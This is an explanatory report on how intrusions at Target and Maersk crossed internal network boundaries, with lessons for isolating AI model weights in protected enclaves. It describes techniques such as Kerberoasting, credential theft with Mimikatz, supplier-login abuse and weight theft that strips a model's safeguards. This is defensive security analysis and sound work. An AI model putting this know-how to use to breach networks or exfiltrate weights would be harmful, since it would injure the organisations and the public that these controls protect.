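# Intrusions that crossed internal network boundaries, and what they imply for isolating AI model weights

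## Network segments, boundaries and protected storage for model weights

Network segmentation divides an organisation's computer network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. Shops, shipping lines, power companies and governments all use it for much the same reason. Most staff need email, the web and outside suppliers, each of which gives an attacker a possible way in, but a few systems, such as payment terminals or power grid controls, matter far more than the rest. The usual compromise is to put those systems, often called the crown jewels, in a protected segment and leave everyone else online.

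An AI company's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up an AI model. The researchers who use the weights daily also need the internet, so one option is to keep the weights in a protected segment of an otherwise connected research network. Intrusions in other industries have tested internal boundaries for years, and they provide some evidence of how much protection such a segment gives. Five of these intrusions have a substantial public record: Target (2013), the Ukrainian power grid (2015 to 2022), the shipping company Maersk (2017), the customers of the software firm SolarWinds (2019 to 2020) and Colonial Pipeline (2021). A sixth, from 2026, involved the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face.

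### How a company network is divided

A network segment is a part of a network with restrictions, set in rules or built into hardware, on the traffic that enters and leaves it. The boundary between two segments is the set of controls that determines what may pass between them. In *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes each segment as a network of its own, with enforcement points at the edges. The most familiar enforcement point is a firewall, a device or program that checks each attempted connection against a list of rules. A typical rule gives a source, a destination and a type of service. For example, a rule might allow machines in the office segment to open web connections to the staff portal. A careful administrator ends the list with a rule that refuses all other connections.

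Plain firewall rules filter traffic by address, so if an intruder takes over a laptop, the firewall still passes its traffic because the address hasn't changed. For this reason, CISA recommends a fuller check. An enforcement point holds the request and sends it to a separate decision point, along with details of the user, device and connection. The decision point applies the organisation's policy, perhaps after checking the device's health or recent threat reports, and the enforcement point carries out the decision. The check may admit an employee on a known laptop during office hours but reject the same login from an unknown device abroad. This makes a stolen password less useful, but does little against an intruder working through an authorised employee's own laptop during office hours.

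Segments also differ in size. A traditional company network may have one segment for all the servers in its data centre, so any infected staff machine can at least try to connect to any of them. Microsegmentation, the approach CISA favours, divides the network into much smaller segments, where a server can connect only to the machines it needs to function.

Many network boundaries are set by configuration. A virtual local area network (VLAN) lets one set of switches carry several networks by labelling the traffic of each. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, rates VLANs and address lists as "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others, and accepts them only as an interim measure. Anyone who gains control of the switches can change the labels. Administrators configure switches and firewalls from the management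 network, so an intruder who controls that network can cross every boundary it manages. The agency wants the management network on separate physical connections wherever possible.

A user usually needs a login as well as a permitted connection, and most companies check logins centrally. On a Windows network, a server called a domain controller does this using Microsoft's Active Directory. In *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), the Australian agency and five partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK call Active Directory the most widely used system of its kind in the world. They say intruders target it because whoever controls it has privileged access to every system and user it manages, including email, file servers and business applications.

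An intruder may not need a software flaw to get that control. Kerberoasting, one of the 17 techniques the six agencies describe, relies on the network working normally. Programs that run on servers often have their own accounts, called service accounts. Any user on the network, however junior, can ask the domain controller for a ticket to such a service, and the ticket is encrypted with a key derived from the service account's password. The intruder takes the ticket away and tries passwords until one decrypts it. If the service account has administrator rights, the intruder now has them too. Staff request such tickets all day, so the attack is hard to spot in the logs.

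A firewall between two segments may protect less than it appears to if the same domain controller manages machines on both sides. The agencies recommend sorting accounts and machines into tiers. The most powerful accounts never log in to ordinary machines, where an intruder could steal their credentials, and no lower tier may control a higher one. Backup servers belong in the top tier with the domain controllers. This is easy to overlook, and doing so would be a serious mistake for a company whose backups include model weights.

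Remote access adds more ways into a network. A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that lets someone at home or at a supplier use the network as if they were inside it. Remote desktop software lets a user see the screen of a machine somewhere else and control it with their own keyboard and mouse. Companies usually protect both with multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a one-time code or a hardware key. This stops many attacks with stolen passwords, but not all. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, notes that an intruder with a stolen web session cookie can bypass some of these checks, because the session has already passed them.

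### From the first machine to the others

The first machine an intruder controls is rarely the one they are after. It may belong to someone who opened a malicious attachment. Moving from there to other machines in the same organisation is called lateral movement. *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (US National Security Agency, 2024) ranks it among the most common techniques that follow a break-in.

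Suppose the first machine is a researcher's laptop. The intruder finds out which other machines will respond to it, then searches it for credentials. These may be saved passwords, access tokens, or the scrambled form in which Windows stores passwords, which an intruder can sometimes use without learning the password itself. The intruder uses these to log in to a second machine, perhaps a shared server, and searches that one too. Eventually the intruder reaches a machine where an administrator has logged in and left usable credentials behind, and can then go wherever that administrator can.

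MITRE lists several variations. An intruder can take over a remote session that a legitimate user has already opened, or use the software that a company uses to install programs on all its machines. An intruder can also place a malicious file in a shared folder or code repository for someone else to open. A USB stick can carry malware into a network that has no outside connections. Most of these methods use connections that the firewall rules allow and logins that the servers accept, and MITRE observes that this can also be a stealthier way to work.

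Industrial companies also separate their IT network, which holds the office systems, from their control network, or operational technology (OT), which runs physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. An intruder who moves laterally from the IT network to the OT network can go beyond reading email and switch off the power.

### Three meanings of "isolated"

People call a segment isolated when they mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion about the famous cases comes from this.

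A segment can be *unreachable*, meaning that no machine outside can open a connection to it, whatever login rights the machine's user holds. The strongest form is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. The Australian Signals Directorate's test of physical separation for vital industrial systems allows no shared switches, routers or computers, and no backup generators or power supplies that someone could control from a less critical network. A firewall that refuses all traffic is a weaker form, because it works only until somebody changes the rules.

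A segment can be *closed to logins*, meaning that its machines accept connections but refuse access to anyone without the right credentials. Most corporate systems described as isolated are probably of this kind. This protection depends on keeping every valid credential from intruders. It also depends on the software that answers connections, because a programming error there may let an intruder run code on the machine without logging in. That cannot happen over a network if no connection is possible.

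A segment can be *self-sufficient*, meaning that it can keep working when the rest of the network is lost. The Australian agency uses "isolation" in this sense in its 2026 advice to operators of critical infrastructure, and uses "physical separation" only for independent equipment. The agency's *CI Fortify* (2025) had set a target for operators to be able to cut off vital systems for three months and still deliver critical services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*, which presents the 2026 advice on behalf of agencies in several countries, describes the aim as keeping essential services running even if intruders have compromised the corporate network.

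Self-sufficiency is hard to achieve because vital systems depend on routine services. The Australian Signals Directorate lists several, including shared login servers, the directory that turns machine names into addresses, clocks, digital certificates, storage and backups. An operator may discover one of these dependencies only when it disappears. The agency therefore advises testing the disconnection of all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies they share.

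None of these properties guarantees the others. A firewall can block every inbound connection to a segment whose machines still rely on the company's name server, so the segment stops working when that server fails. A power plant may be able to run disconnected for three months and still accept remote logins from a contractor during normal operation. For critical infrastructure, the agency suggests a graduated plan in which staff close remote access first and cut the remaining links one by one as the threat grows. This suits a service that has to survive an attack, but it helps much less against the theft of a file, because the operator has to notice the thief and disconnect the segment before the copying is done.

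The agency warns that disconnecting a system also creates risks: the system falls behind on security patches, staff outside see less of what happens on it, and people start carrying data in on removable media, which may be infected.

### Model weights, and three ways to lose them

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND argued for concentrating on weights because they are the product of expensive training and a thief can use them for far less. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen model requires computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves.

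The owner of stolen model weights may never notice the theft, because the original stays in place, and nobody can undo it. Much of the harm falls on other people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a deployed model's safeguards sit in or close to the weights, so whoever holds the weights can remove those safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful. According to the same report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible if one distinguishes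 leaks from theft, but the leaks still show that losing a copy is permanent.

An intruder who tampers with a model might alter the stored weights, or add material to the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. The company would then go on using and selling the compromised model. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes hashes and digital signatures, which are short codes that no longer match if anyone changes the file. These detect changes made after the code was computed, but they don't detect poisoned training data, because the company would unknowingly sign weights that were already compromised.

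Destruction is the simplest of the three. The company loses the weights, or ransomware locks it out of them, and it has to restore a backup or train the model again. That could ruin the company, but it doesn't give anyone else a dangerous model.

Theft, destruction and malicious modification call for different defences, which sometimes work against each other. Backups are the obvious protection against destruction. RAND also lists them as a way to reduce theft, which is hard to accept because every backup is one more copy to steal. A cap on outbound data hinders a thief but doesn't stop an attacker from sending in a small malicious change. RAND deliberately limited its 2024 study to theft and left the integrity and availability of models to others. Evidence from the older intrusions about how someone crossed a boundary applies to model weights more readily than evidence about the damage that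 followed, because wiping a server is very different from getting several terabytes out of a building.

### The weight enclave

A weight enclave is a protected network segment for the machines that store model weights or use them directly. The most detailed public design is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 study. The attacker at this level is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

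The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. Researchers develop and train models there and use them internally. It can span several sites, including remote offices, but every room with access to it must meet strict physical requirements, including shielding against stray radio signals, entrances with interlocking doors and a ban on wireless devices. Encrypted links join the sites, and each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights to train a model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave.

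Enclaves block activity by default and run only programs that have been tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, which is how most machine-learning researchers work. All experiments, including those the protected models devise, take place in the outer network. A hardware limit on outbound traffic backs up the other controls.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", but they also provide managed interfaces through which code enters and users send requests to the models. A segment that answers requests over a network is not air-gapped in the ordinary sense. They presumably mean that the air gap surrounds the outer network, and that the enclave within it has a very strict boundary with a few openings.

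An enclave with no openings would be useless to an AI company. The table lists eight connections that a working enclave needs in some form. The risks in the last column are inferences from the techniques described above.

| Connection | Purpose | Safeguards in the SL5 draft | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in | New training and inference software | Testing and a cryptographic signature before deployment | Hide malicious code in a program that the company then signs |
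| Training data in | Material for the model to learn from | A separate staging area, automatic screening, human review of flagged items | Poison the data and so tamper with the model |
| Researchers' sessions | Requests to the model, control of training runs | Access through an API, a fixed menu of permitted requests | Use a stolen login, or a flaw in the interface |
| Model outputs out | Answers, measurements, results | A hardware limit on outbound traffic; trimming of outputs inside the enclave | Smuggle weights out among the outputs |
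| Checkpoints copied | Saved states of a training run, for backup or transfer | Encrypted physical media for anything above the limit | Steal the copy from a less protected place |
| Updates | New versions of operating systems, drivers and firmware | For AI chips, only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Compromise the supplier |
| Monitoring | Logs and alarms for security staff | Traffic analysis, tamper-evident logs | Take over monitoring software, which often has wide access |
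| Administration | Repairs, accounts, settings | Approval by two people for sensitive operations on weights and keys | Use a stolen administrator account |

The draft is more specific about the upper rows than the lower ones. It mainly covers measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips, and leaves much of the daily operations to existing US government standards and later versions of the draft. That order is reasonable for the task force, but a company reading the draft today will find less on patches, logs and repairs, the kind of routine work that gives administrators and suppliers standing access.

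Some of these connections could in principle be made one-way with a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, because code, training data and updates all travel inwards. But most network software expects a reply to what it sends, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly installed diode can disrupt a system by dropping the initial exchange that two machines use to set up a connection. Researchers' sessions could not use a diode because they need data to travel in both directions.

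RAND observes that people use weights constantly but seldom need to read them freely. This makes weights easier to protect, because a researcher can get an answer from the model, or a score on a test, through an interface that never exposes the file. Model architecture is much harder to guard, since far more people need to know it and an engineer can leave with it memorized.

### When the research network stays online

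A company could build the inner half of this design and leave its research network connected to the internet. The result would look much like the SL5 enclave on a diagram, but it would be considerably weaker because it would rely on the inner boundary alone. The standard puts its enclaves inside a network with no external connections.

To get near an SL5 enclave, an outsider first has to get something or someone across an air gap, such as a recruited employee, an infected drive, a doctored chip, or a poisoned dataset that survives the screening. At the connected company, a convincing email may be enough. Once the intruder controls one researcher's laptop, they are in the research network and can start trying the eight connections.

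A thief also has a shorter way out at the connected company, where the stolen data arrives on a machine that can upload it. Data that leaves an SL5 enclave arrives on a network with no route to the outside, so the thief must then get it out of that network too.

A less obvious difference is that Thiergart and colleagues allow code that has not had full human review, including experiments written by AI models, to run on the outer network so that researchers can work quickly. This code runs in confined environments with limited privileges. The air gap is presumably a large part of why this is acceptable. A company that copies the arrangement without the air gap is running such code on machines connected to both the internet and the enclave.

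The connected company still has an outer boundary of sorts, with firewalls, multifactor authentication and a security team, and these will stop many attackers. But email, web traffic and suppliers' logins cross that boundary all day, and CISA tells organisations to design on the assumption that intruders are already inside. On that assumption, the inner boundary has to stop intruders without help from the outer one.

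Companies have practical reasons to keep model weights on a connected network. A full air gap slows research, and a company that sells access to its models has to run them somewhere customers can reach. RAND treats this need for constant online availability as a serious constraint on how far anyone can isolate a commercial model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. An inner segment on a connected network is therefore a realistic option for a company, and the older intrusions are the best available evidence of how such segments fail.

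### Four questions for each case

Even a famous, expensive and well-documented intrusion can reveal little about internal boundaries. Four questions help establish what a given case is evidence of.

1. *Was there a protected boundary?* Some organisations had a firewall with strict rules around their most valuable systems. Others had a line on a diagram, or nothing.
2. *What permitted path or right led across it?* This might be an open connection, a shared administrator account, a remote-control tool, a trusted update or a supplier's login. The answer matters most to a designer, who can then look for the same path among the connections of a weight enclave.
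3. *What did the intruder do on the other side?* Copying data, altering it, destroying machines and operating equipment take different amounts of time, access and outbound traffic.
4. *How good is the public record?* Court filings, government investigations and forensic reports by named firms carry more weight than anonymous briefings. Where nobody kept logs, the lack of evidence for a crossing doesn't count for much.

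Not all of the five older cases involved an intruder getting past a boundary that the organisation had set up around a protected segment. Colonial Pipeline halted its own pipeline after an attack on its office systems, so that case is about the pipeline's dependence on those systems. At Maersk, the malware spread across a network with few internal boundaries. SolarWinds' customers installed the intruders' code themselves, as part of an update they had good reason to trust. Counting all five cases as failures of segmentation would overstate what is known about how well segmentation works where an organisation has seriously tried it.

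## Reachable from a supplier's login: Target, 2013

Reachability is whether one machine can open a connection to another. To open one, the first machine sends a short request to the second machine's address and specifies a port, a number that stands for a particular service such as web pages or file sharing. If no firewall drops the request and a program is listening on that port, the second machine replies and the two can exchange data. A password matters only after the connection is open, so a stolen login is useless against a machine the thief cannot contact.

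An intruder can also reach a machine in steps. Suppose a supplier's laptop can connect to a billing server but not to a shop till, and the billing server can connect to the till. An intruder on the laptop who takes over the billing server can then reach the till, even though a test from the laptop would have failed to connect to it. Administrators tend to write firewall rules one connection at a time, so they can easily miss what the rules allow in combination.

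In late 2013, intruders used a refrigeration contractor's login to break into the US retailer Target and steal about 40 million payment card numbers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is the fullest official account of how the breach unfolded. The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination, so several steps in the account rely on unnamed sources.

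### From a contractor's email to the tills

The contractor was Fazio Mechanical Services, a small firm in Pennsylvania. At least two months before the theft began, someone there apparently opened an email carrying malware that collected passwords. Fazio was using the free version of an anti-malware program, which doesn't scan for infections in real time. The free version's licence also forbids business use, as the security journalist Brian Krebs pointed out (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014).

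The intruders then used the stolen login at Target. An investigation by US states, summarised in the Connecticut Attorney General's *AG Jepsen* (2017), found that they entered a "gateway server" on or about 12 November 2013. Krebs's sources had dated the entry three days later. By 28 November the intruders had loaded card-stealing software onto a small number of tills, apparently as a trial, and two days later it was on most of the tills in Target's US stores.

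The software was a customised version of BlackPOS, which criminals could buy for about $2,000. *Breaking the Target* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. The tills were Windows computers, and card details passed through their memory unencrypted before being sent for payment. BlackPOS started up with Windows, identified the programs likely to be handling the card reader, and searched their memory for card data. It saved what it found in an encrypted file, named to look like part of Windows, and sent the file to a server elsewhere on Target's network. The malware contained that server's address and a login for it, so whoever prepared it already knew something about the internal network.

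The intruders had taken over several internal servers, which collected the card data from the tills and passed it to a machine that could reach the internet. The tills never had to contact the outside world, so blocking their own internet access would have made no difference. From 2 December the intruders sent out 11 GB over about two weeks, far less than the weights of a large AI model. The data went to a server in Russia, and by some accounts also to hacked machines in Miami and Brazil. The malware worked only between 10 am and 6 pm Central time, presumably to hide among ordinary business traffic.

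Target's security tools detected some of this activity. Its Symantec antivirus software flagged one of the servers around 28 November. A newer detection system from the security firm FireEye raised an urgent alert each time the intruders installed or updated their export software. The first FireEye alerts came on 30 November, two days before any card data left the company, and more followed on 2 and 3 December. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's administrators had switched that function off, and nobody acted on the alerts. The alerts carried the generic label "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought Target's team might have taken them for false alarms.

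Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted it. The company removed most of the malware by 15 December and told the public on 19 December, a day after Krebs broke the story. In January it disclosed that the intruders had also taken names, addresses and other contact details of up to 70 million customers. Public accounts don't explain how the intruders reached those records.

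### What the contractor's login opened

Fazio said its connection to Target was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management", and that it did no remote monitoring or control of heating, cooling or refrigeration for the retailer. The popular story that the Target hackers came in through the air conditioning is wrong, but its origin is easy to see. When KrebsOnSecurity (2014) first named Fazio, the day before the company's statement, it also quoted a security expert at another large retailer, who explained that chains often let outside firms monitor store temperatures remotely.

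Fazio had an obvious interest in playing down its role, but former Target employees similarly told Krebs that contractors had access to a billing system called Ariba, a portal for projects and contracts called Partners Online, and another portal for property development. The air-conditioning version of the story might lead defenders to look for odd equipment on the network, but an invoicing account is ordinary, and a large company will have issued a great many of them.

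Sources disagree about what kind of login the intruders stole. The Senate staff thought it was probably for the Ariba billing system, but in a later article Krebs said it was for the VPN that Fazio's technicians used to connect to Target's network. The states' phrase "gateway server" could fit either.

A billing portal and a VPN would call for different fixes. A supplier who logs in to a billing portal exchanges data with one web server. To get further, an intruder would normally have to find a flaw in that server, run code on it and attack other machines from there, so the fix is to restrict what the server can contact inside the company. A VPN puts the supplier's machine on the company's network, where it can reach whatever the firewall rules allow. An intruder may not need a flaw at all, so the company has to restrict the supplier's account.

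No one has publicly established how the intruders got from the supplier's access to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the billing portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network, which is plausible but only an informed guess. One clue is an account called "Best1_user", which a management program from BMC Software normally creates. Krebs and analysts at the security firm Dell SecureWorks suggested that the intruders had exploited this default account to move around, though nobody could say how they got its password. Shu and colleagues instead treat "Best1_user" as a name the intruders chose for their own back door, presumably because it would look familiar.

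### What Verizon found inside

Within days of the public announcement, Target hired security consultants from Verizon to attack its network and report what they could reach. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained the confidential results. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine.

The internal test ran from 21 December 2013 to 1 March 2014. The consultants started inside the network and found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the tills and servers in stores. From the core of the network they could communicate with tills directly. In one instance they took over a set of scales at a deli counter and used it to contact tills in a different store. (The scales belong to the test and played no known part in the theft, although people sometimes mix up the two.)

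Logins gave little further protection. Target's staff weren't following its password policy. The consultants found a file of valid credentials stored on several servers, database servers with weak administrator passwords, and web server software that still used its default password. They got into other systems without a password by exploiting known flaws in unpatched software. They eventually obtained a domain administrator account, which gave them full access to the network. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of the 547,470 passwords they had collected, or 86 percent.

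Verizon also tested Target from the internet, between 3 and 14 February 2014. Its consultants found some vulnerabilities but could not get control of a single machine. By then Target was repairing many critical faults within a day or two, so the later test was of a better-maintained network. Even so, the results contrasted sharply with those of the internal test, which was still running at the time. A company that relied on the external test alone would have thought it was well protected. The 2013 intruders did not need to break in from the internet, because they had a supplier's password.

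Target did apparently try to divide its network. Shu and colleagues report that it had firewalls and used VLANs, the labelled virtual networks that share one set of switches. This is compatible with Verizon's findings, because a router that connects two VLANs normally passes traffic between them unless someone has written rules to block it. A network can therefore be divided into VLANs while every machine can still contact every other. Nobody has published Target's router settings, and Verizon tested after the theft, so we can only infer that the network was probably no better divided in November than in December.

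Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told senators that the company had been certified in September 2013, three months before Verizon arrived, as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard, which card companies require merchants to meet. Someone stole Fazio's passwords around the same time.

The certificate and the test results could both be accurate. Target told its investors that an independent assessor had examined "the portion of our network that handles payment card information", while Verizon's consultants tested what they could reach from the rest of the network. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Krebs that the standard did not require separate networks for payment and other business. Anton Chuvakin, who has written a book on the standard, replied under the article that in practice it "kinda does", because a merchant must either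 segment its network or make all of it compliant, and most choose to segment.

That choice gives a company a reason to keep the audited portion as small as possible, which may leave some remote logins outside it. The standard required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, but Ariba was not technically related to the tills, and a former Target manager recalled that the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor. The strictest rules might therefore not have covered the supplier's login, even though an intruder could start there and reach the tills.

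The assessor may also have missed something, or the network may have changed after September. In any case, an audit can easily record that a control exists without showing that it works. Target had a password policy, for example, but testers who tried the passwords got into 472,308 accounts.

### Would segmentation have stopped it?

The usual verdict on Target is that proper segmentation would have prevented the theft. Shu and colleagues list poor segmentation among the company's main mistakes, and the Senate staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Both are reasonable criticisms of Target. The stronger claim, that segmentation would have stopped these intruders, needs four things to be true:

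1. The intruders entered somewhere outside the card network.
2. They travelled from there to the tills across Target's own network.
3. They used connections that the business could have done without.
4. Target could have blocked those connections and kept them blocked.

There is good evidence that the attackers entered Target's systems outside the card network. The states' investigation confirmed that they used the supplier's credentials to get into a gateway server, and there is no public evidence that the supplier, Fazio, worked with the tills.

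The attackers very likely also moved across Target's own network, although no published log shows it. The malware contained internal addresses, and it spread from a small trial to most of the tills in about two days, too fast for someone to have installed it by visiting stores with a USB stick. It seems to have been distributed from a central point.

This also makes it doubtful that the connections were unnecessary. A chain with more than 1,800 stores needs some way to send prices and software updates to its tills, and even a strict firewall has to let that traffic through. If the intruders took over the system that distributes updates, the firewall would have let BlackPOS through too. The account name associated with BMC's management software is only weak evidence that something like this happened. Verizon showed that Target's network had many connections with no plausible purpose, such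 as the one from the deli scales to another store's tills, but it could not show that the thieves had used any of them.

Shu and colleagues also suggest that the retailer check every program meant for its tills and sign each one with a secret key. The tills would hold the matching public key and run only programs with a valid signature. Even if the path to the tills had stayed open, BlackPOS would then have failed to start unless the intruders had also managed to get it signed. Tills suit this method because they run few programs and one company controls them all. A weight enclave is similar, and the SL5 draft has the same rule for enclaves.

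Target had already tried to segment its network, but the segmentation did not restrict Verizon's consultants at all. Better rules might not have been enough either, because of the password problem. An intruder with a domain administrator account could have looked for a machine that the rules allowed to contact the tills and logged in there. Shu and colleagues favour a "zero trust" design, in which the company identifies, authorises and monitors all internal traffic, but they concede that this takes a great deal of computing power and is inconvenient on large networks.

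Even perfectly isolating the tills might have left the other 70 million records exposed, since nobody has said publicly where they were or how the intruders reached them. Restricting outbound traffic might have protected more of the data. The Senate staff suggested allowing Target's machines to upload files only to a list of approved servers, which would have blocked uploads to unapproved servers in Miami as well as in Russia.

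Strict internal rules would probably have slowed the intruders and made them easier to detect. We can't tell whether the rules would have stopped the theft, because the intruders' route has never been published. Delay also helps only if someone responds in time, and Target's staff did not respond when they had two days' warning. Verizon found no enforced boundaries inside Target's network, so the breach is good evidence of what can happen without effective boundaries, but poor evidence that enforced ones fail.

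### Suppliers' logins at AI companies

AI companies give access to many outside firms, including some that evaluate models, supply training data or run models for customers. A company that keeps its weights in an enclave on a connected research network needs to know what each firm's accounts can reach, both directly and through other machines. An evaluator, for instance, doesn't need a connection to the machines that store the weights or to the researchers' network. The safest arrangement is probably to put suppliers on a separate network segment, where machines can send requests to the model through one narrow interface but can't open any other connection inward.

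Attackers still commonly get in with stolen supplier credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an incident at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, affected three of its customers in October 2026. Uber said that an attacker had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier, without triggering Uber's alerts. Notion reported that the exposed data included chat transcripts. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Some contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension in a cache for Cursor's marketplace. A list of what Fireworks' key could open directly would have included the records but perhaps not the marketplace.

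A supplier's login was also involved in an incident at Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release and had used the model regularly since.

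According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out where the model was by combining that person's credentials with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, another supplier, which recruits people to help train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the Mercor data revealed the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. The intruders at Mercor had got in through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

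If these reports are right, the model's protection depended partly on people not knowing its address. When the group guessed the address, the machine there evidently accepted the connection, either directly or through the contractor's systems. It then accepted a contractor's login for a model that the group was not supposed to use. The guess would have failed against a service that refused connections from everyone without a specific need for that model.

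This was unauthorised use of a model, and there is no report that anyone took its weights. The headline *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is misleading because "leaked" suggests that someone did. A company can end this kind of access by cancelling a login, but that would not stop a thief who had a copy of the weights. Unauthorised use of a model with dangerous abilities can still do harm, although this group reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as making websites, to avoid notice.

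The thin public record rests largely on one unnamed person, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and on a short statement from Anthropic. The company said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own systems. When the trade site VKTR reported on the incident, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the company had ended the access. The incident therefore doesn't show how well Anthropic isolates its weights. It does suggest that a leading AI company could restrict a model to a short list of organisations and still lose control of who used it because of one contractor's login.

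David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, which made such a failure close to inevitable. His point is a strong reason not to let the security of the weights depend on all of them keeping their passwords safe, though it may be too fatalistic about access to a model.

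### Testing reachability from the inside

To run the equivalent of Verizon's internal test on a weight enclave, the company lists every connection that the enclave is supposed to accept, with its source, destination and port. Testers then try to connect to every enclave machine from a range of starting points, such as a researcher's laptop, a supplier's account and a piece of office equipment that people don't usually think of as a computer. Any reply to a connection that isn't on the list is a fault, even if the machine then requires a password. Target's network had this kind of fault, because a till replied to a connection from a set of scales.

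One round of testing is not enough, because an intruder can reach the enclave by moving through several machines. The testers should next assume that an intruder has taken over each machine with a permitted connection to the enclave, and find out who can reach that machine. A server that passes approved code into the enclave may be well protected from the internet but open to half the research network. The testers also have to check which machines can be reached from inside the enclave, since Target's card data left through internal servers that the tills could contact.

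The result is valid for the day of the test. A single new firewall rule can undo it, so the company has to repeat the attempts after every change to the network, and preferably run them continuously and automatically. It has to test the claims of outside partners in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that test environments built by a partner were mistakenly connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that they had no internet access. Trying to contact one outside address before each evaluation would probably have exposed the error.

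This kind of test finds only connections that shouldn't exist. The enclave's approved connections will pass even while an intruder is using them with an administrator's password.

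## Administrator rights shared across the network: Maersk and NotPetya, 2017

Once an intruder can reach a machine, what they can do there depends on the rights of the account they use, such as the right to read files, install programs or create other accounts. A firewall does little to limit these rights. Suppose a company lets only one server connect to its weight enclave, but the research network's administrator account also works inside the enclave. An intruder who steals that account and takes over that server can log in to the enclave as its administrator, even if the firewall blocks every other connection.

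In June 2017, malware called NotPetya wrecked most of the Windows computers at the Danish shipping company A.P. Møller-Maersk, apparently because it had gained control of one very powerful account. Maersk carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers, who many believe worked for Russian military intelligence, were targeting companies that did business in Ukraine, and Maersk was one of thousands of such companies. Most of the public detail comes from later talks by Maersk's technology executives, who were well placed to know but whose figures don't always agree.

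### How NotPetya spread

The attackers first broke into Intellect Service, a Ukrainian software firm. About 80 percent of the country's businesses, including Maersk's office in Odessa, used its tax program, M.E.Doc. The attackers hid a back door in the program's updates, as intruders later did in the SolarWinds case. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a timeline compiled from public sources for the US Department of Energy, dates the infected download at Maersk to 22 June, five days before the attack began.

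NotPetya had two ways to spread from the first machine to others. One was to steal the credentials that Windows keeps in memory so that users don't have to retype a password for every shared folder. A program with high enough rights can read these credentials. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, had written a tool called Mimikatz to prove this, and NotPetya's makers adapted it.

Igal Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, traced how the malware then spread. It collected the names of workstations and domain controllers, and if it could reach a domain controller, it also looked up which address ranges were in use. It then tried the stolen credentials on each machine it found, through a shared folder that Windows reserves for administrators. If a machine accepted them, the malware copied itself across and started the copy with ordinary administration tools. This worked even on fully patched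 machines, because Windows treated the activity as routine work by an administrator.

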